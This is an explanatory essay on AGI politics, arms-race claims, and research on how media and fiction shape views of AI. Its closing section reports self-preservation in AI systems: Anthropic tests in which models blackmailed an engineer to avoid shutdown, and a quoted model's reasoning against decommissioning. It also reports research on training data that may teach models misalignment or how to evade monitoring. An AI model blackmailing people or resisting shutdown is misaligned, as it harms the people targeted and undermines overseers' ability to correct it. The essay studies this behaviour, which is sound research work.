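In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that engineers train modern AI without directly choosing its goals. They compare this to evolution, which trained people to seek out sugar, after which people invented sweeteners with no calories. A system trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness in training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop anyone from building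 superintelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended the book but said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. Others who took the danger seriously thought the title claimed far too much, because people might catch the problem in weaker systems first.

The Future of Life Institute's statement followed in October. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did figures from both the political right and left, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

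These campaigns made the subject respectable across American politics but did not change federal policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, much as the technology companies had wanted.

### Was China racing?

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could help start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He wrote that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he could find only one country where powerful people said they were trying to win a race to AGI. He thought the real race was among companies, most of them American, and that many people who spoke of a Chinese threat stood to gain from doing so through investment, government contracts or lighter regulation. He called the story of a race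 between countries dangerous for much the same reasons as in 2018.

He and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, set out some of the evidence in The Wire China later that year. Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the leadership had not made it a national goal. Leaders wanted factories, hospitals and small firms to use existing AI. Transformer adds that the government's main plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely used technology like electricity more than a weapon.

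Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say that they want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues also point to a plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and to reports that Beijing had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret programme would also not appear in a published plan. Some analysts take the contest as given. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the US and Chinese governments as knowing that AGI is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first.

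*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors expect the race to intensify, but they disagree about what makes it dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, uncertain approach to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to stop a breakthrough that its rival is nowhere near making.

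The rivalry over chips, exports and military uses of AI is real, but a country can compete fiercely in those areas without trying to build AGI first. Through 2025 there was good evidence that China was competing in those areas, but very little that its government was racing to build AGI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. The record up to 2025 counts against that claim, because American companies had spent years racing openly towards AGI while Beijing had mostly chosen to spread existing AI through the economy.

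China's restraint may not last. Its companies had fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever-larger models would have been a poor strategy for them even if the government had wanted AGI. More chips or a frightening American breakthrough could change China's strategy. According to Transformer, a participant at a Shanghai conference in summer 2025 said the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

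### Kokotajlo on secrecy

In April 2025, AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo set up to produce *AI 2027*, published his *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce a new ability, and he expected them to wait longer with AGI because they would fear public anger, competitors and a government shutdown. He thought they would still tell the White House, because a president who was in on the secret would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

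A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was aligned, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to ignore. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that this group believed was safe. If the system were aligned, that group would have more power over everyone else than anyone has ever had.

He wanted companies to publish what their newest systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe. He also wanted them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, while keeping secret the files needed to copy the systems. He thought this could bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

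Kokotajlo had thought openness was bad because announcing a milestone would make rivals "accelerate and race harder". He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would by then be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He observed that the Manhattan Project had hidden the atomic bomb from Congress, but Stalin's spies had kept him well informed about it.

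Kokotajlo admitted he was not confident, and both reasons have weaknesses. American companies probably know less about one another's work than Chinese intelligence does, so an announcement could still help a domestic competitor by showing which line of research had worked. Lawfare argues more generally that competitors copy and reverse-engineer new AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. Kokotajlo's first reason is also hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence. If the Chinese government is not yet racing to build AGI, news that an American company has built it could persuade China to start.

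His argument concerns an existing project in a race that has already begun. A supporter of the 2017 argument could accept everything he says and still believe that keeping the subject obscure was wise at the time.

### Which predictions of 2017 came true

The LessWrong contributor expected and feared that once AGI stopped seeming ridiculous, people would see it as a way to take over the world. Aschenbrenner and the commission wrote almost exactly that, and several of Biden's officials seem to have believed it.

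The predicted arms race only partly happened. The United States restricted chip exports, its companies raced one another, and politicians of both parties talked about beating China. But Congress did not create the AGI programme the commission had proposed. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research. China had not visibly entered a race to AGI by the end of 2025.

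In 2025 ridicule and racing went together, though the contributor had also assumed that ridicule would hold racing back. Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent and Sacks mocked the doomers, while both served an administration that promised global dominance in AI. A government can race for markets and military advantage without believing in AGI, and it has less reason to be careful if it finds the danger laughable. Ridicule of the whole subject might have slowed an arms race, as the contributor hoped, but ridicule of the danger alone is more likely to speed one up.

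Transformer, drawing on the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years later, a commission appointed by congressional leaders proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. There was still no evidence that China had one, but AI systems could now write essays and computer programs. Better AI may have helped change Washington's mind, though the comparison does not isolate its effect, because technology companies were also spending much more on lobbying. That explanation fits the earlier pattern, in which governments responded to AlphaGo but ignored the warnings of 2014. The stock market and the president also reacted to DeepSeek's model within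 a week.

Ideas about AGI did influence the chip controls, but through a small group of officials rather than the public. The officials who designed the controls included people from research centres where staff worried about AI's long-term dangers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. They imposed the controls a month before ChatGPT came out, when most voters had never thought about AGI. Less public attention to AGI would not have stopped them, because they had got their ideas about it from specialists.

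Washington therefore became interested in AI mostly because the technology improved. Publicity, lobbying and specialist advice had more effect on the policies people there wanted than on their interest, which is why the same Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, could be cited in favor of both deregulation and tighter export controls. Even if everyone worried about safety had kept quiet after 2017, officials would still have seen ChatGPT and R1, and AI companies would still have told them about China.

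## What studies show about films, news coverage and public opinion

Hardly any of the people who argued over *The Terminator* had checked their claims about how the film affected opinions of AI. A few researchers have studied the question more carefully by counting what newspapers print about AI, showing people headlines, videos and a full-length film, and asking which warnings would make them act. Their results suggest that a news report about extinction makes people more worried, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that films have shaped public opinion, and almost none about officials.

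### What newspapers print about AI

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. The newspaper wrote about AI far more often after 2009, and its coverage was consistently more hopeful than fearful. In summarising the study, Anthis and colleagues mention growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Readers therefore encountered the fears that Musk and Hawking voiced in 2014 along with a good deal of optimism. The study covers only one American newspaper and stops six years before ChatGPT.

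More recent coverage has also been less apocalyptic than critics of the press tend to assume. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms in each article. Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 described at least one harm. Half of those (50.6 percent) covered harms to society, mainly economic damage and political deception, and a third (32.9 percent) covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24 percent of the articles describing harms mentioned an existential risk, which is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of the whole collection. Right-wing outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

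These figures are approximate. The team could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles it had listed because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably under-represented. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 harms with their own, they found that it had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category, and they left the categories it handled worst out of the results. Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story, and doesn't reflect that a reader may remember one headline about human extinction for longer than ten about privacy.

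Anthis and colleagues studied language instead of harms, using software to group words that appear in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. On Twitter, one group of words about films included "terminator" and "robocop", and another group included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". In the newspapers, "doomsday" was in the same group as "autonomous weapons". Journalists seem to write about human extinction and autonomous weapons in similar terms, although these are different problems. The groups don't show what readers conclude from this language.

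### Experiments with "killer robots" and a friendly one

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons complain that this phrase uses films to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noticed that both sides assumed the phrase worked. They tested that assumption and described the test in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

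Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, calling them "killer robots" in some versions of the questions. They also asked which popular science fiction films and series each person had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving an opinion on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the questions about films first.

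The effect of question order on these fans is experimental evidence, because the order was randomly assigned. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who test enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance, so the result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, which Young and Carpenter take as a sign that Americans fear the weapons themselves. But people don't always know where their opinions come from.

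The experiment also can't show what Americans would think if *The Terminator* had never existed. Nearly everyone in the sample had probably known stories about robot uprisings since childhood, whichever version of the survey they got. The experiment measured the effect of a reminder, which may be small because the idea is already so familiar. The survey was also about armed robots, and opinions about AGI could respond differently.

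In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of watching a full film, though not a frightening one. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about the inventor of a time machine and has nothing to do with robots. Students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea afterwards of what a robot could do for an elderly person. They scored one point higher than the other group on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later.

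They were not clearly more willing to use such a robot, though. The estimated difference was only 0.16 points, and with so few students the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The film caused the clearer idea, but the later links are only correlations. Students who already liked robots might have scored higher on all of these measures.

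Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had a different effect. If their main result applies to such films, someone could watch *The Terminator* and remember Skynet vividly without forming a new opinion on what governments should do about AI. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on a film about an AI takeover, or on *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about hopes and fears surrounding AI.

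### Why surveys of science fiction fans settle little

Most of the other evidence on films comes from surveys that compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't, and the results are mixed. Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers were warier of armed robots, but other researchers have found heavy viewers more favourable to AI, gene editing and robotic space probes. In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing a way to upload human minds to a computer, even though the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds enslaved and repeatedly electrocuted.

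None of these surveys can show that films changed anyone's mind. Someone who is already excited about technology will probably watch more science fiction, so the opinion may have come before the viewing. Some other trait could also explain both. In the 2024 survey, for example, men and younger people were more likely to support mind uploading. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, politics and several other characteristics, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Following science and technology news was also linked to support for mind uploading, more strongly than watching science fiction was. This would be expected if both habits partly reflect an interest in technology.

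To find out how films affect opinion, researchers would have to assign films to viewers at random, as Appel and colleagues did, or follow the same people for years. Surveys also can't easily detect an influence that reaches everyone. If *The Terminator* had made all Americans slightly more afraid of AI, including those who know the film only from jokes, comparing viewers with non-viewers would show no difference.

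### What a single article or video can do

News reports are easier to test, because researchers can choose ones that participants haven't seen. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns to raise public awareness of extinction risks, ran such a test in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans online and divided them into seven groups of 50, and each group read one article or watched one video. Both before and after, participants named the three events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

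All seven items raised the average estimate and the average level of concern. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article raised the estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC each raised it by about 9 points. Another *TIME* article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4.

One of the videos was the Fox News report on the White House briefing where people laughed at a question about extinction. It raised the average estimate by about 8 points, roughly as much as a video from *The Economist*. It raised concern by only 0.7 points, the least of any item and about half as much as *The Economist*'s video. This is slight evidence that people can take in a warning even when others are laughing at it. The average may exaggerate the effect, because the median estimate in that group moved much less. A few people with very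 large changes may account for most of the increase.

The Observatory had run a first round in December 2022 with 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, but their support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. This result bears on the low-profile argument's assumption that people who take AGI seriously will want their own side to build it. However, the participants were members of the public, and officials would be the ones to start a military programme.

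The biggest weakness of both rounds is that neither had a control group, which would have watched something unrelated and answered the same questions twice. People who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity, and are then asked again what might wipe out humanity, can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Without a control group, the Observatory can't tell whether they changed their minds or gave that answer to be polite.

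One of the Observatory's measures is also biased toward finding an effect. It reports the share of participants who added AI to their list of threats, or moved it up, after seeing the item. This share was 52 percent for *The Economist* and about 30 percent for the two Fox News items. The measure counts anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so it would have shown a gain even if people had changed their answers at random.

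The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. This is plausible, but with 50 people in each group, the difference between *The Economist* at 52 percent and CNN at 48 percent is only two people. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects, so a person who raised their estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity from 13 to 20 percent may have returned to 13 percent within days.

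### The distraction objection

Many critics of extinction warnings raise the distraction objection, which holds that the more attention these warnings attract, the less goes to people whom AI is harming now. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public weighs extreme risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

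Critics who raise this objection often don't explain how the distraction would happen. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues offered an explanation in the magazine *Noema* that July. They argued that people and institutions can attend to only so much at once, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so once enough prominent people are discussing extinction, others join in and everything else gets less attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, was more concerned about resources, and warned that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones would divert money and lawmakers' time.

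Legislators have raised the same objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article about AI and global justice, reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain called fears for human existence exaggerated. The committee told policymakers not to let these fears distract them from problems such as cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material, though it accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. The article also argues that when rich countries dwell on extinction, they attract more investment into the digital economy while overlooking the harm that economy already does in poorer countries.

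Warnings about extinction from AI don't necessarily distract people from its present harms. People who start to worry about one danger from a technology may become more alert to its other dangers, or they may pay less attention to something unrelated, such as sport. The objection that these warnings are a distraction also depends on how likely extinction is. Few people would call a probable catastrophe a distraction, so people who disagree about the probability will usually disagree about the objection too. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

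### Testing whether extinction headlines distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

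In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five headlines on one of three subjects: AI as an existential threat, its present harms, or its benefits. Each headline came with a short introductory text. To keep the writing style consistent across subjects, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

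The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
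| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and this study had a control group, unlike the Observatory's tests. Only one figure in the other three rows shows a fall, whereas the distraction objection, if right about public concern, would predict falls in all three. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten.

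That fall only just missed statistical significance after the correction, so it deserves attention. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many, a few striking results will appear by chance. They ran the June experiment partly to check the earlier results, and in it the headlines had no significant effect on the perceived impact of present harms. The June participants were all American, while half of the May participants were British, so the published results don't rule out a small distraction effect among British readers, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

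In February, the extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. This fits the idea that one danger can draw attention to another, but the effect was smaller in June and no longer significant. Whichever headlines they saw, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

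Her wording is suitably careful, because the participants read five headlines and answered straight away, which is very different from living through months of coverage. They also didn't have to choose between risks, so they could give extinction and biased software the same high score. The objection is about what happens when people do have to choose, since a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time.

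### Money and lawmakers' time

Funding after the warnings of spring 2023 gives the objection little support. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its previous large grant, which was $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also increased its annual grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which rejects talk of AI extinction. In November, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on work largely about AI's present effects.

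Governments also continued to address present harms. Biden's executive order that October was mostly about them, and in the second half of 2023 members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The Bletchley summit is a better example for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Its organisers answered that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

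These examples make a severe and immediate loss of support unlikely, but they can't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations might have given even more to groups that work on present harms, or they might have given less, because the alarm made AI causes of every kind more fashionable. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing legislatures that heard the warnings at different times, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were not designed to measure this. The evidence on public concern mostly goes against the objection, while its claims about money and laws remain largely untested.

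### Which warnings make people want to act

People can fear something without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign, though they accept that AI could cause it and want governments to prevent it. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks.

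In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. They therefore had to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's ratings let people call everything important.

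Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most of the groups examined, though it did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth out of six. Messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing well whatever their wording.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for this. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. They say *The Day After* avoided the last problem because many people in 1983 remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The experiment did not test any of these explanations. The research on reminders of death is also weaker than they suggest, since about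 twenty laboratories jointly tried to reproduce one of its best-known findings and failed.

A ranking of this kind shows which messages people preferred, but not how many people they persuaded. Existential risk could come last and still persuade a fair number of people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt "what's even real", did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Similarly, better-written messages might have raised existential risk's ranking.

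Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which ones people found compelling. Their focus groups suggest that people may not act on a message they find compelling. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

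Outside the experiment, Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The timing suggests that one family's story interested people in regulation more than years of warnings from scientists had. Search counts are a rough guide, though, because someone can support a law without looking it up.

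These findings are consistent with people worrying about AI but ranking other problems higher. In several polls, about 60 percent of people say they are worried about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use the attention these other issues already get by talking about AI and work, or AI and children. They expect this to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

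Public concern about jobs and children may not lead to laws that reduce existential risk from AI. Voters angry about lost jobs may want retraining schemes or a tax on automation, and parents may want age limits on chatbots. A politician could satisfy both groups without requiring tests of whether an AI system might escape human control. A campaign about jobs and children would help with existential risk only if the resulting laws also covered the most capable models, or if regulating AI once made it easier for politicians to do so again. No experiment has tested either possibility.

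### The missing evidence on officials

Nearly all of this research studied members of the public, most of whom were paid to answer questions online. The claims about ridicule and arms races concern a few thousand ministers, legislators, generals and advisers, who are hard to recruit for studies and unlikely to admit that a film influenced them. They also have briefings and rivals to consider, so they may not react to a headline as survey participants do.

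Researchers have mostly studied officials indirectly. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events. She noted that scholars often claim a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely look for it in observational data. The campaigners she interviewed can describe how they use science fiction to try to influence governments, but not whether it persuades diplomats.

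In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive an email containing a story, expert information or neither. Stories were as effective as expert information, and each raised engagement with the emails by more than 30 percent. This makes it more plausible that a vivid account could get a politician's attention even on a technical subject. But the emails presented AI as a matter of ethics or economic competition, not extinction, and clicking on a link doesn't show how a legislator would vote.

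## Stories about AI as training data for AI, 2025–2026

Culture might also affect safety without changing anyone's opinion. Developers train language models on a large share of the text on the internet, including novels, film summaries, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model could learn from this text that AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly when a developer turns it into an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, stories such as *The Terminator* and technical warnings about AGI have both contributed slightly to it.

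### From text to behaviour

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. To predict detective novels and science fiction well, it has to learn how detectives and computers usually talk and act in those stories. The resulting model can continue a text in the manner of almost any character but has no settled character of its own.

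The developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, and its replies depend on what it learned to associate with AI assistants from its training text. Chatbots like ChatGPT were rare before 2022, so many older descriptions of conversational AI are fiction or speculation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the mix of good and bad tendencies a model gets from its training text its "alignment prior". The text can affect the model's replies without containing sample conversations, because a model can learn a general statement from an essay and apply it in a different setting.

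In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good replies and rewards it for producing more of them. This strengthens the helpful assistant character and weakens the others. But no set of examples covers every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. An assistant that has only practised answering questions might behave well until someone gives it access to a company's email and it finds a message about its own replacement, a situation more common in film plots than in customer service examples.

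Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He also worried that such text could help a model get around security and monitoring. This is a separate danger, because adding a well-behaved character to the training data would not remove what a model had learned about its monitors. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on small ones and, if the results held up, persuade a large company to try them at full scale. He told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

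### Varying what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models often performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text after a filter removed documents about AI and hostile non-human characters such as HAL, roughly 9 percent of the total. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, in which AI systems facing difficult choices behaved either badly or well. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

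The team then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The machine-written documents covered scenarios from 2,671 of the questions. The team kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

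The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
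| Extra good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Extra bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Extra good examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions and survived post-training. Bad examples spread throughout training made the model slightly worse on the questions they covered and no worse on others, and after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bad examples did lasting damage only when the team added them near the end of pretraining. Films and forum posts are scattered throughout a model's training text, so they are closer to the bad examples that did no lasting damage.

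The filtered model provides the best evidence on whether existing culture does harm, because the text removed from its training data was not written for the experiment. It chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, though post-training closed more than half the gap. But the filter removed neutral news and safety research as well as stories about evil computers, so the result can't show how much fiction contributed. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, so some of its bad choices may reflect guessing or position bias rather than a preference for the bad option.

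Tice and colleagues also tried fiction on its own, using stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories worked far less well than short articles about AI systems making the right choice under pressure. Much of a story is scenery and plot, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own shutdown. If so, frightening stories may not teach a small model much either.

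The experiment tested the models only with multiple-choice questions, because models of this size can't reliably carry out long tasks. Choosing an answer to such a question is very different from sabotaging a company. The team could also afford only one training run for each mixture of text, so some of the odder results may be due to chance.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model working at an invented company learns from emails that someone is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some versions, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in up to 96 percent of runs. Models from other developers also resorted to blackmail.

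In May 2026 Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail attempts on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). News outlets around the world covered the claim, including Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

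The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful, claiming only that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. It mainly argues that Anthropic's own safety training for Claude 4 had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools such as email, so in the test the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training depended on the name.

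Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations by training it on stories they had generated about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. This reduced bad behaviour, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit lasted through further training.

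This shows that good stories can help a large commercial model, which Tice and colleagues had not managed with a small one. It doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. To test the cause, Anthropic would have had to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed anyone, and it has not published such an experiment. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* makes a similar complaint, that the research has little to do with the claim the company attached to it. ("Hyperstition" is a name for the idea that writing about something helps to bring it into existence.)

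Kutasov and colleagues also got good results without stories, by training Claude on conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of bad behaviour on three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, though the company adds that this can't rule out other dangerous behaviour. However, Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the test. So was Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

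### Other explanations

The blackmailing models often gave reasons. In one transcript, a model given the goal of serving American interests wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". This is Omohundro's argument for why a machine would resist being switched off. The model could have learned the argument from the many people who have repeated it online, or it could have worked it out from the goal in its instructions. The transcript doesn't show which. If the model worked it out, removing stories like *The Terminator* from its training data would not have helped.

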